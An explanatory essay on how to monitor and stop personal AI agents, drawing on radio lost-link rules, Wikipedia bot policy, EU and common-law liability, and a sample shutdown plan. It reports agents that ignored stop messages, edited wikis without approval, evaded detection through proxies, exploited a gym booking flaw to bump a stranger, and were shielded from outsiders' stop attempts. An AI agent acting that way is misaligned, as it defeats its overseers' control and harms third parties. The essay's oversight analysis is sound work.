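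Section 97.213 requires a remotely controlled amateur station to have a control link sufficient for the control operator to do the job. The station must also have something that limits its transmissions to "no more than 3 minutes in the event of malfunction in the control link", as worded in FindLaw's *Telecommand of an amateur station*. The limit was the same in 2026, according to Syfert's *Telecommand of an amateur station*.

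Losing control of the station is reason enough to stop transmitting, even if nobody has shown that it is causing interference. The section does not explain why, but a rule that required proof would work badly. Someone would have to hear the interference, trace it to the station and reach the control operator, who could not switch the station off because the link was down. A false alarm does little harm, because the station only goes quiet until someone repairs the link, whereas a stuck transmitter can keep everyone else off a frequency for hours.

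The same rule would limit the damage from a personal agent, regardless of its cause. An agent that sends four unwanted messages a minute could send only 12 after losing its link, even if its owner took all day to notice. The timer has to be at the transmitter's end because a stop signal can't cross a broken link. An agent's timer likewise belongs on the agent's machine or at a service that controls its credentials, not on the owner's phone.

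The requirement that the control link be sufficient is easy to overlook. Summer Yue could send messages to her agent the whole time it was deleting her inbox, but none of them stopped it. By the standard of section 97.213, she had no adequate control link, although her chat app was working normally. An operator testing the link should therefore check that a stop command still stops the agent, not just that the app is online.

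The three-minute rule tests whether the control link works, not whether the operator is available, so a program can check it every minute all night without waking anyone. But the rule would not stop an agent whose operator is in hospital while the link still works. That would take a dead man's switch that shuts the agent down unless the operator responds, perhaps once a day. Neither safeguard would have stopped the agent MJ Rathbun, whose operator remained in contact and let it run.

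### Stopping on an official's notice

Part 97 also lets an FCC official end unattended operation. If a Regional Director gives notice that a station is interfering harmfully with others or not transmitting as it should, its operator has to end automatic control and needs the director's approval to resume it. The duty has remained through amendments to the section, which CustomsMobile lists from 1995 to 2015. In the older version in Chan Robles' *Subpart B—Station Operation Standards*, the notice comes from a District Director.

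The notice ends automatic control, but the section does not order the station to stop transmitting. An amateur could apparently continue with a control operator at the controls, unless another rule prevented it. A similar compromise is useful for a personal agent. After a complaint, the owner could switch off its timers and incoming triggers and use it only while watching it.

The FCC may be slow to stop a station this way, because the section sets it no deadline and it first has to learn of the interference and find the source. Stations must transmit their call signs, which helps identify the source. A remotely controlled station must also display a copy of its licence and a label with the name, address and telephone number of the licensee and at least one control operator. Only people at the site can read the label, so a listener fifty miles away has to rely on the call sign.

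### What Wikipedia requires of bot operators

A Wikipedia bot is a program that changes pages without a person deciding on each edit. As of May 2024, English Wikipedia's bot policy required operators to get approval for each task before the bot began it. The policy's reasons are that bots can edit far faster than people, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and a malfunction can cause severe disruption.

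The operator publishes a request that describes the task and how often and how fast the bot will run. The Bot Approvals Group, volunteers with technical experience, usually allows a short trial first. During the trial, the operator has to review the edits and repair any mistakes. For simple, uncontroversial tasks, the group may skip the trial.

Much of the policy uses the word "should", so it matters which duties are firm.

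| Duty | Force in the policy |
|---|---|
| Get approval for each task before running it | Required |
| Identify the operator's own account on the bot's user page | Required |
| Make sure that someone will deal with messages about the bot | Required, as a condition of operation |
| Repair the damage if the bot goes wrong | Required |
| Give the bot a separate account whose name marks it as automated | Expected; the bot must edit only while logged in to its account |
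| Keep to 20 edits a minute or fewer | An accepted norm, unless the approval allows more |
| Give other editors a way to switch the bot off | Optional |
| Publish the source code | Encouraged |

Operators should also not use the bot's account to answer messages about the bot. MJ Rathbun's operator instead told the agent to deal with comments itself.

At the speed limit of 20 edits a minute, a bot can make 9,600 edits in an eight-hour night, which would take a person 80 hours to review at 30 seconds each. Wikipedia's bot policy therefore also asks operators to run all but the most urgent tasks at a rate that permits review. This limit is more useful for an agent that writes prose, because someone has to read each edit for its meaning. An operator can apply it by capping the agent's outgoing actions each day at the number they are willing to read the next morning.

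The stop button is optional, and Wikipedia does not depend on it, because any administrator can block a bot's account and the block works whatever the bot's code does. Many bots do have a stop button. A bot can, for example, check a particular page and stop when an editor changes the text there. When a bot causes serious trouble, editors should try its stop button first if it has one.

A stop button is less disruptive than a block because it can switch off one faulty task and leave the others running. How quickly it works depends on how often the bot checks the stop-button page. A bot that checks before each edit stops almost at once, while one that checks every ten minutes could make 200 more edits at the normal maximum edit rate.

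Wikipedia's bot policy sets the strictest monitoring duties for the most powerful bots, which have administrators' rights. Their operators must already be administrators and must watch the bot closely during trials and after code updates. They should shut it down at the first sign of incorrect behaviour. The policy treats neglect as misuse of an administrator's tools. Similarly, a personal agent with a payment card needs more attention than one that can only read a calendar.

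Wikipedia has no real equivalent of the radio rule on lost contact. A bot loses its approval if both it and its operator have been inactive for two years, so the rule does not apply to a bot that keeps editing after its operator has left. The Bot Activity Monitor, listed in a Wikipedia glossary, notifies operators when a bot has stopped editing. It catches crashes but would not flag a bot that kept editing and making mistakes. Other editors have to notice those mistakes, and perhaps also that nobody is answering their messages.

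### TomWikiAssist: an AI agent without approval

Wikipedia editors applied the bot policy to an AI agent in March 2026. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an account that used OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude to write articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the style as AI-generated and flagged it on March 6. When they asked, the agent admitted it was an AI. According to ForkLog, the editor Ilyas Lebleu then blocked it as an unregistered bot.

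It is unclear how long the agent had been editing. The Wikipedian and IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) both date its first edits to the first week of March, which would mean the volunteers caught it within days. But Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) quotes a post in which the agent claimed to have been editing for weeks.

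The operator, Bryan Jacobs, is chief technology officer of Covexent, a financial company. According to *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), a post on the agent's own blog, Jacobs set a general direction and the agent chose the articles. He did not review the edits before they went live, and "learned about them the same way the editors did". The agent also had not filed a request for approval.

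The approval rule could not prevent any of this, since it relies on operators to apply, but it made the bot easier to stop. Lebleu had to prove only that nobody had approved the bot, not that its articles were wrong. The articles may not have been very bad. The Wikipedian calls one a competent summary and says the agent caused more drama than damage, and even the agent wrote in its post that the block was fair. As with a lost radio link, the absence of control was reason enough to stop. This standard also stops unapproved bots that do good work, but volunteers cannot check a machine's output at the machine's speed. As Lebleu told Adair (2026) in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

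The block did not cover the account's talk page, which blocked users can normally still edit. Several days later, Lebleu asked there what the agent was for. The agent answered at length and gave a name for its operator, which was a problem because Wikipedia has strict rules against revealing people's identities. It then posted a complaint about an editor's conduct and lost access to the talk page too. Under the bot policy, the operator should have answered instead.

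The complaint concerned a string of characters that makes Claude refuse to continue, the same method that people had tried on MJ Rathbun. The Wikipedian reports that the string silenced the agent the first time and failed the second. An editor who searched the agent's public code found signs that the operator had changed it between the two attempts. The string may not have caused the first silence, because another editor blocked the account at about the same time and the agent may have had nothing more to answer. But if the editor read the code correctly, the operator had worked to prevent outsiders from stopping the agent this way without offering them a better one. The string is a poor stop control in any case because an operator can filter it out, whereas the block did not depend on the model.

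Jacobs told 404 Media that Wikipedia lacked important material that the agent could probably add, and called the ban an overreaction. In a later interview quoted in Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*, Jacobs described the editors as "quite disoriented and terrified". Jacobs's objection has some merit, since by the agent's account the editors barely discussed the edits themselves. But the policy already offered a supervised trial to find out whether the agent did good work.

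Some editors also doubted that rules written for fast, high-volume bots would catch an agent that edits at a human pace. The policy's definition of a bot does not depend on speed, so it seems to cover such an agent, though finding one is harder. On March 20, Wikipedia adopted a broader rule that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite articles, except to copyedit one's own text or to translate. Editors approved it 40 to 2, according to Beutler Ink.

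The new rule settles most arguments about whether an agent's articles are acceptable, but gives operators little reason to be open. ForkLog reports that Lebleu worries other agents have an incentive to hide, since admitting to being an AI leads to a ban. On March 19, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and used residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes.

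### Who can stop the machine, and at what cost

The radio rules and the bot policy contain four different stops.

| Stop | Who or what triggers it | How fast it works | What it takes to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio: lost link | The failure of the link | Within 3 minutes | A working link |
| Radio: official notice | An FCC Regional Director | On notice, which may come late | The director's approval |
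| Wikipedia: stop button | Editors whom the operator allows to use it | At the bot's next check | Someone switches the task back on |
| Wikipedia: block | Any administrator | As soon as an administrator acts | An administrator lifts the block |

Only the lost-link rule works even if nobody notices a problem. The others depend on a person who is awake, has seen the harm and knows where to report it. But they can catch a machine that is doing something wrong while fully under its operator's control.

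For a hobbyist, getting permission to run a machine is usually a bigger burden than having it stopped. A timer on a radio link is a small addition to a station, and when it goes off, the amateur loses some time on the air. Approval for a Wikipedia bot can take weeks. *Bots/Requests for approval/CopyPatrolBot* (2024) concerns a bot that reports possible copyright problems. Its operator filed the request on February 19 and got a 30-day trial 23 days later. On April 30, 71 days after filing, the request was still open. Newcomers may wait longer, because Wikipedia's bot policy expects applicants to be experienced editors in good standing. Wikipedia's *Not ready to be a bot operator* advises people whose requests end quickly to keep contributing and not to run the bot without approval.

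Someone who wants to try out an agent over a weekend will find an approval requirement out of proportion and may skip it. Wikipedia's bot policy reduces the problem with two exemptions. Without approval, operators can make a few test edits on practice pages, and they can run a bot that affects only their own user pages as long as it isn't disruptive. They need approval once the bot starts changing what other people see. The same distinction works for personal agents: an owner can experiment freely with an agent that writes only to the owner's files, but should look up a site's rules before letting the agent post there.

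### An agent needs no licence

Radio amateurs need a licence and Wikipedia bots need an account, and both sets of rules rely on an authority being able to take these away. Nobody needs permission to install OpenClaw, and no official can order an OpenClaw agent to cease automatic operation everywhere. An agent that loses access to one site can go to another. TomWikiAssist, for example, published its complaints on its blog and on Moltbook after Wikipedia blocked it.

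This objection does not affect the lost-link rule, because the machine carries out the rule itself, without a gatekeeper. An agent's owner can adopt the rule voluntarily, but careless owners won't, whereas the FCC's rule binds careless amateurs too.

The best reply about stops triggered by outsiders is that each platform can control access to its own space. It can set conditions for automated accounts, watch what they do there and shut them out, without knowing what the agents do elsewhere. Even a few rules help. The Fedora project, which produces a version of the Linux operating system, allows bot accounts if they have a wiki page explaining what the bot does and how to contact the people running it. If a bot causes immediate problems, anyone affected can ask a named team to disable it. *please document bot account policy*, a request by the contributor mattdm, quotes the whole policy in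 three sentences. Both rules would have helped Scott Shambaugh when MJ Rathbun attacked him, because he had nobody to contact and no obvious team to ask.

The reply works less well for small sites. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, reports that OpenAI's agents began posting on a dormant German wiki on May 24. A moderator noticed and cleaned up on June 2, 20 days before the activity stopped, but the agents kept returning and made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16. When they stopped on June 22, researchers took this as a sign that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut them down, according to Fortune (2026). A volunteer who can delete pages but can't keep a persistent visitor out is a weak gatekeeper. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports unauthorised activity on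 other sites, including a high school teacher's chemistry wiki.

Large platforms can also miss unapproved bots. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported that OpenAI agents had edited its wikis without the disclosure and approval that bots need (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). The edits appear to have begun on May 12, nearly five months earlier, and the foundation found them only after cases on other sites prompted it to look. As Willison notes, the agents were editing sandbox pages, which exist for practice, so the edits probably misled few readers. But this also meant fewer people were likely to notice them.

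Some site owners prefer to keep all agents out. The technology blog Wandering Thoughts blocks every AI agent it can recognise because of abuse by AI companies' crawlers. This is reasonable for one person with limited time, but it treats a well-run agent with a named operator the same as a reckless one, so operators gain nothing by being honest. Platforms that want agents to identify themselves have to offer something in return, as Wikipedia does when it relaxes some technical limits for approved bots. Agent identifiers would make such arrangements easier, but only for operators who benefit from using them.

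Private messages are the largest gap. When Chris Boyd's agent sent more than 500 messages, each recipient could block the number but could not stop the agent from writing to anyone else. The phone or mail company could have cut it off, but had no quick way to tell a faulty agent from a customer who sends many messages. For private messages, the operator therefore has to provide the kill switch that a platform would otherwise provide.

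Wikipedia encourages newsletter bots to let people opt out of non-critical messages. An agent's owner can go further by adding a line to each message sent outside the household, explaining that replying STOP will pause the agent. A separate program, not the model, has to look for the reply and pause the agent. It then alerts the owner, who alone can restart the agent. Pranksters could misuse the STOP reply. Wikipedia suggests protecting a bot's stop page against abuse, and an owner can similarly ignore requests from addresses the agent has never written to. For most household agents, an occasional needless pause means a late reply or a postponed errand.

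## What the law requires of people who run agents

Most of the law that applies to people who run personal agents takes effect after an agent has harmed someone, when that person seeks compensation and a court asks why nobody switched the agent off. Few laws impose a duty like the one in US radio rules, which require a remotely controlled station to stop transmitting within three minutes of losing its control link, whether or not it has harmed anyone.

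An operator can leave an agent unwatched all night without breaking any rule and still have to pay for the harm it causes. A business can be fined for poor monitoring even if nobody was hurt.

### Personal use under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes duties in advance, mainly on providers, who develop AI systems and supply them under their own name, and on deployers, who use them. The definition of a deployer in the European Commission's *Article 3* excludes anyone who uses the system for a "personal non-professional activity". Article 2(10) contains a similar exemption, which remains in place after this year's revision of the act, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

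Someone whose agent sorts family email or books exercise classes therefore has no deployer's duties under the act, even if the agent runs unattended for weeks. The exemption depends on what the operator uses the agent for, and harm to a stranger does not by itself remove it. An operator in the EU who ran an agent like MJ Rathbun as a hobby could probably rely on the exemption.

Courts might still read the AI Act's exemption narrowly. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has a similar exemption for purely personal or household activities. In the 2014 Ryneš case, a man had fixed a camera to his house to catch whoever kept breaking his windows. The EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption did not cover him because the camera also recorded the street. By the same reasoning, running an agent that writes to strangers might not count as a purely personal activity, though the AI Act's wording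 differs and no court seems to have decided the point.

The exemption also covers only deployers. Under the act, putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a hobbyist who builds an agent from parts might count as its provider, though the definition also requires a provider to use its own name or trademark. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) calls self-hosting a typical borderline case even for companies. Provider status would make little difference for a household agent, because a provider has few duties unless the system is high-risk. The main duty would be to make sure that people who deal with the agent can tell it is an AI.

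### What changes for a freelancer or a small firm

A freelance designer who uses the same agent to answer clients is a deployer, because the work is professional. For most tasks, this adds few duties. Deployers have to support the AI literacy of their staff and of others who operate the system for them, but since this summer's revision they do not have to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

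Article 50 adds disclosure duties, including for deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest (*AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026). A deployer who publishes such text must disclose that AI wrote it unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A firm whose agent posts about local politics without anyone reading the posts first could not use that exception.

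The act's provisions on monitoring and stopping apply only to high-risk systems. Its Annex III lists uses that generally make a system high-risk, including selecting job applicants, assessing people's credit and grading students. The list covers an agent that ranks a firm's job applicants, but probably not one that schedules their interviews.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The system must then halt in a safe state. A button that leaves applications half sorted, with some candidates already rejected, might not meet this requirement.

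Article 26 is about use. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists what a deployer of a high-risk system has to do:

- give the job of oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
- monitor the system, following the provider's instructions
- suspend its use, and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, on finding reason to think it may present a risk as the act defines one
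- report serious incidents immediately
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months

The duty to suspend is the closest the act comes to a kill-switch duty for a user. It begins when the deployer has "reason to consider" there may be a risk, so a firm should not wait for proof of harm. The duty to report is narrower because it covers only serious incidents, which are death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A few hundred unwanted emails would not normally qualify.

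A small firm can also take on a provider's duties by accident. *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that a deployer becomes a system's provider if they change its intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. A shop owner who sets up a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants could therefore have to meet the design requirements, including the stop control, as well as the rules on use.

| Operator and task | Role under the act | Main duties |
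|---|---|---|
| Private person, family email | Exempt as a deployer | None as a deployer |
| Freelancer, client email | Deployer | AI literacy; disclosure of some published content |
| Small firm, ranking job applicants with a system sold for this | Deployer of a high-risk system | Oversight, monitoring, suspension, reports and logs |
| Small firm, ranking job applicants with a general-purpose agent | Probably also the provider | The same, plus the design rules, including a stop control |

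Most personal agents fall outside the stop and oversight rules for two separate reasons. Their operators are private individuals, and tasks like sorting mail or buying groceries are not on the high-risk list. Developers cannot always rely on the second reason. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that a disclaimer in the terms of service does not keep a system out of the high-risk class if the provider's materials make high-risk uses reasonably foreseeable.

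Data protection law may require more of a freelancer than the AI Act does. The GDPR requires those who control personal data to secure it. If an agent sends a client list to the wrong person, the freelancer has to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the freelancer normally has to tell the people affected too.

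### The postponed start dates

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the uses in Annex III. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, postponed that date. Its recitals cite late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight.

The new dates are December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The institute's *Article 26* gives the same dates for deployers' duties. A system already in use on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, though public authorities have a separate deadline. It is unclear how this will work for agents whose software changes every few weeks.

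The disclosure rules of Article 50 have applied since August 2, 2026, so a freelancer in the EU already has to consider them. In another year, the act could also require a stop control or monitoring, but only for a task on the list.

### Negligence and an unused off switch

In common-law countries such as the United States, Britain and Australia, a stranger harmed by a carelessly run agent would often sue for negligence. They would have to prove that the operator owed them a duty of care, that the operator breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of damage.

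The duty can arise even if the operator did nothing wrong at first. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, someone who realises, or should realise, that their earlier act has created an unreasonable risk of physical harm has to take reasonable care to prevent it. This applies even if the risk was impossible to foresee at first. An operator who learns that their agent is switching off a neighbour's heating therefore cannot rely on having set it up sensibly.

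For breach, the best-known American test comes from a case about an unattended vessel. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank. The employee responsible for it had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

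B < P × L

Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. He did not require anyone to be there at every hour, which suggests that a person who runs an always-on agent may not have to watch it constantly.

Suppose an agent has a one in 1,000 chance each night of causing $2,000 of damage to other people's property. The expected loss is $2 a night. That is too little to justify hiring a night watchman, but it adds up to $730 a year, which easily justifies spending an hour setting limits. Now suppose a neighbour phones to report that the agent is doing damage. If the operator thinks there is an even chance that the neighbour is right, the expected loss rises to $1,000, while stopping the agent still takes only a minute. Courts rarely calculate like this, but the calculation shows why the case for breach is so strong when an operator has both a warning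 and a working off switch.

An operator who avoids reading logs so as not to receive warnings can still be negligent, because negligence also covers what the operator should have known. A court may regard the failure to look as careless in itself. By late 2026, an operator would also struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an OpenClaw agent deleting mail or spamming strangers, because newspapers around the world had reported such cases.

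Under the causation requirement, ignoring a warning can make an operator liable only for the harm that acting on it would have prevented. Suppose the agent sends four unwanted messages a minute from 1:00 a.m. to 4:10 a.m., 760 in total, and the operator gets a warning call from a friend at 2:00 but goes back to sleep. Deciding to stop the agent and then stopping it takes ten minutes, so it would have sent 280 messages even if the operator had acted on the call. Ignoring the call caused the other 480. The operator might still be liable for the first 280, but only if the set-up was careless, for instance because it had no limit on messages.

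Many claims fail on the last requirement, damage. Mallesons' *Agentic AI*, an Australian law firm's guide for organisations, discusses negligence in terms of injury, death and damage to property, and predicts that courts will examine the safeguards and the amount of human oversight. Negligence claims for annoyance, embarrassment or purely financial loss are much harder to win, so someone who received 50 strange messages from Chris Boyd's agent would probably get nothing.

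Scott Shambaugh's complaint about the false accusations would fall mainly under defamation law, where failing to shut off an agent can also count against its operator. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California court considered a defamatory message on the wall of a tavern's toilet. The tavern's owners had not written it, but a bartender had heard about it and left it there. The court held that a jury could find the owners had republished the message by failing to remove it within a reasonable time. An operator who leaves an agent's attack online after a complaint is in a similar position, and controls both the agent that wrote it and the page where it appears.

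### California's AB 316 and the autonomy defence

Mallesons advises organisations to assume that they are liable for what their AI agents do. An employer can sometimes argue that a worker who went far outside the job, and not the employer, did the harm. Mallesons doubts that this argument will succeed for AI agents, which are neither employees nor agents in the legal sense. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, whose website chatbot had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares.

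Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law has no exemption for personal use, so it covers hobbyists as well as companies.

Under AB 316, an operator can no longer defend against a claim by saying the agent acted on its own. The law does not create a duty to monitor an agent or make operators liable for everything it does. The injured person still has to prove the claim, and the operator can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it or that another party shares the fault. But the operator needs to be able to point to their own precautions, such as limiting the agent to ten messages an hour and stopping it when the first complaint arrived, preferably with logs to support them.

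### The EU's new product liability directive

Negligence depends on whether someone took reasonable care, but under product liability a maker can be liable for a defect without having been careless. The EU's new product liability directive, Directive 2024/2853, counts software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A hosted agent whose stop button did not stop it would likely be found defective. Courts can consider a system's ability to learn after its release, and the maker can remain responsible for defects caused by its later updates. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume the defect once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

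The directive mostly helps operators as customers. It compensates private individuals for injury, property damage and the loss of data not used professionally. If a company's agent wiped a family's photographs, the family might have a claim against the company, but a person who lost only time or a place in a queue would have no claim.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for defects in that software. A hobbyist who changes an agent for use at home is not a maker, but a freelancer who substantially modifies agents and sells them to clients may be. National law still governs claims that an operator was careless, because the European Commission withdrew its separate proposal for an AI liability directive in 2025.

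### The gym booking of August 2026

An Australian case illustrates how these rules divide responsibility. ABC News reported on August 10, 2026 that a man it called Andrew had asked his OpenClaw agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to book him into a popular gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking system and reserved classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the agent then removed the first customer on the waiting list for another class, which moved Andrew from fourth to third. He told it to reverse the change, but it could not.

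The agent itself reported the removal, and Andrew objected. But the harm was done in a single act, so preventing it would have required a control set up beforehand, such as an approval step for changes to other people's bookings.

Accounts disagree about the order of events. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, which relies on the ABC's report, the agent had removed the other customer before Andrew asked to move up. Sharma says Andrew asked first. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports public scepticism about the story because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products.

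Andrew's position depends on whether the removal came before or after his request. If the removal came first, he had asked only for a class, and the question is whether he should have foreseen the removal. If his request came first, he had asked for a result that the gym did not offer, which is how the security researcher Florian Roth saw the case, according to The Next Web. Andrew's position would be even worse if he already knew that the agent had got around the booking limit, because that was a warning that it would exploit flaws to complete a task. A careful person would have paused the agent at that point.

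Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer quoted by The Next Web, listed four parties who might be liable: the user, the designer of the agent software, the model's developer and the operator of the booking system. Liability would depend largely on what Andrew had authorised and what risks anyone could reasonably have anticipated. The table applies these factors to each party.

| Party | What it might answer for | Main obstacle |
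|---|---|---|
| Andrew, the operator | Breaking the gym's terms; carelessness in giving the agent free rein | The loss is tiny and probably not one that negligence law compensates |
| OpenClaw's authors | Releasing an agent without adequate safeguards | The software is free, comes with no warranty and works with many models |
| Anthropic, the model provider | A model that exploited a flaw when it should have refused | Andrew chose the software and the access; the exact model is not public |
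| The gym and its software supplier | Failing to protect one customer's place from another | The customer would have to show a broken promise or a loss |

Criminal law is a separate risk. Offences of unauthorised access or modification usually depend on what a person intended and knew, so an operator who is surprised by an agent's act is in a much better position than one who tells it to go ahead. Good intentions may not be a complete defence, because laws on unauthorised access may not distinguish defensive acts from offensive ones, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*. An operator who finds that an agent has exploited a flaw should therefore report the flaw without having the agent test it again.

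Andrew had the agent draft a report to the software supplier and approved it, but nobody appears to have contacted the customer who lost the place. The gym's staff could perhaps have restored the place by hand, so calling the front desk might have repaired more of the harm than any of the legal claims in the table.

In California, AB 316 would have prevented Andrew from arguing in his defense that the agent acted on its own. He could still have pointed to the flaw in the booking system, or argued that nobody would expect a request for a gym class to end this way. The second argument is weaker for the next operator because the story has been in the news.

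### Official guidance to users

Government guidance does not usually bind a hobbyist, but a court can use it as evidence of what a careful operator would have done. The day after the ABC's report, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, published a notice about the gym case. It advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to avoid giving them broad access. It also recommends that a person review, approve and monitor an agent's actions, particularly when the agent deals with outside services or other people. The notice does not advise on how to stop an agent.

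China's authorities had given more practical advice months earlier. In February 2026, a security platform of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology warned that badly configured OpenClaw installations were open to attack, and told users to check their internet exposure, permissions and stored credentials. In March, it advised users to give the agent the fewest permissions it needs and to require a second confirmation or human approval for important actions such as deleting files or sending data. It also told them to keep audit logs and, if they see suspicious behaviour, to disconnect the gateway at once and reset their passwords. These last steps cover two of the four levels of stopping, but an operator would still have to cancel the agent's other keys.

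Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and written for organisations. It recommends limiting what agents can reach, requiring human approval at significant points such as irreversible actions, monitoring agents after release, and having a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline. One person can do all of this at home, though the framework's division of roles among managers, developers and security staff has no household equivalent.

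Data protection authorities have focused on what agents can access. In February 2026, the Dutch authority compared OpenClaw to a Trojan horse and advised people not to install it on systems that hold sensitive data, such as financial records or identity documents. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office pointed out in January that organisations remain responsible for data protection when they use agents. Following the Dutch advice rules out much of what people want such an agent to do, but running it on a separate machine with its own email account is a reasonable compromise for many tasks.

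The official guidance is most consistent about access and approval, and contains much less about running agents overnight. Human approval works for an agent that can wait until morning, but if the agent can't wait, an operator who follows the guidance still has to decide what should happen when an alert goes unanswered.

### Who should carry the duty?

The case for holding the operator responsible is that nobody else is as well placed to prevent the harm. The operator decides which accounts the agent can use, benefits from its work and can switch it off. OpenClaw's developers cannot see that an agent is insulting someone's landlord, or stop it. A duty on operators also gives people a reason to think before they connect a payment card. Without that duty, the losses would fall on strangers who never chose to use the agent.

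One reason to make developers and platforms responsible for stop controls is that a developer can build one good control and give it to everyone. If the operators of some 220,000 OpenClaw installations each spent an hour building their own, the work would add up to more than a century of full-time labour, and many of the controls would still be faulty. When OpenClaw changed its stop phrases after Summer Yue lost her emails, the change protected every operator who installed the update.

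Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology, told Information Age that OpenClaw gives a model tools and the ability to plan "without strong guardrails". Asked about the gym case, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, said that any agent software could have done this and that the latest models from the leading laboratories usually refuse such behaviour. That may be true, but the safeguard then depends on which model the operator chooses.

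Placing the whole duty on developers would cause other problems. Volunteers who give software away might stop if they had to pay for every misuse, and anyone can copy open-source code and remove its controls. Developers also cannot know, when they set defaults, what each operator would consider harmful. Platforms are better placed to act as gatekeepers, like brokers under the US market access rule. The Australian Signals Directorate accordingly used part of its notice to advise online service providers to scan their software for flaws and check users' identities properly. But a small gym cannot inspect every customer's software, and it usually relies on a supplier for its own.

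Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, call for joint efforts by researchers, developers, deployers and regulators. This is sensible, but everyone can easily neglect a shared duty unless each party knows its part. The fairest way to divide the duty is by what each party controls. Developers should be responsible for making sure the stop command works and the default settings are safe, because operators can hardly check either before something goes wrong. Operators should be responsible for the access they grant and for what they do after a warning, because nobody else can do these things for them. A company that hosts an agent controls much more, so it should carry correspondingly more of the duty.

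This division still leaves some victims without compensation. Developers of free software may owe nothing, and the operator may be anonymous, in another country or unable to pay. Home insurance often covers accidental injury and property damage, but it may not cover a defamatory post or a stranger's financial loss. Stopping the agent early is especially important for those harms because victims can't rely on being compensated later.

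## A monitoring and shutdown plan for one person with one agent

An operator decides what an agent can access and what happens after a warning, and one person can plan for both. Ruth, an invented operator, is a schoolteacher who lives alone and maintains a small open-source program in her spare time. Her OpenClaw agent runs on a rented Linux server. It answers routine email about the program, comments on bug reports and proposes code changes on GitHub, and buys things like cables and web hosting with a payment card. On a normal day it sends about eight emails and posts three or four times on GitHub, and it buys something about once a week.

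The limits in Ruth's plan are her own choices. Someone with a busier agent would need higher limits, but should still be able to say how much harm each one allows in the worst case.

### Before launch: accounts, access and a way to complain

The agent gets its own email address and its own GitHub account, both labelled as belonging to an AI agent. Ruth forwards it only mail about her program, so it never sees her bank's warnings or her login codes. Password resets for the agent's accounts go to Ruth's address. On GitHub, the agent can propose changes to one project but cannot approve them.

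Ruth keeps the passwords to these accounts in a small relay program on an old laptop at home, so the agent does not hold them. When the agent wants to send an email or post a comment, it sends a request to the relay, which checks it against Ruth's limits, then sends and records the message. The agent has no login on the laptop. If the laptop loses its connection, nothing goes out, which is the safer way for the relay to fail.

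Writing the relay takes some programming. An AI coding tool could write most of the code, but Ruth has to test every limit herself, because a faulty relay may be worse than none if she relies on it.

The laptop also copies the agent's files from the server every night, so the agent cannot delete the backups. *OpenClaw Security Hardening*, a small operator's guide, recommends backing up the configuration, workspace and memory files and testing a restore every three months.

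The last task before launch is to set up a public contact address. People who get an email from Ruth's agent never signed up for it and have no settings page where they can turn it off. Each email and the GitHub profile therefore give an address that reaches Ruth without passing through the agent. Anyone can pause the agent by writing to that address with STOP in the subject line.

### Caps on messages and spending

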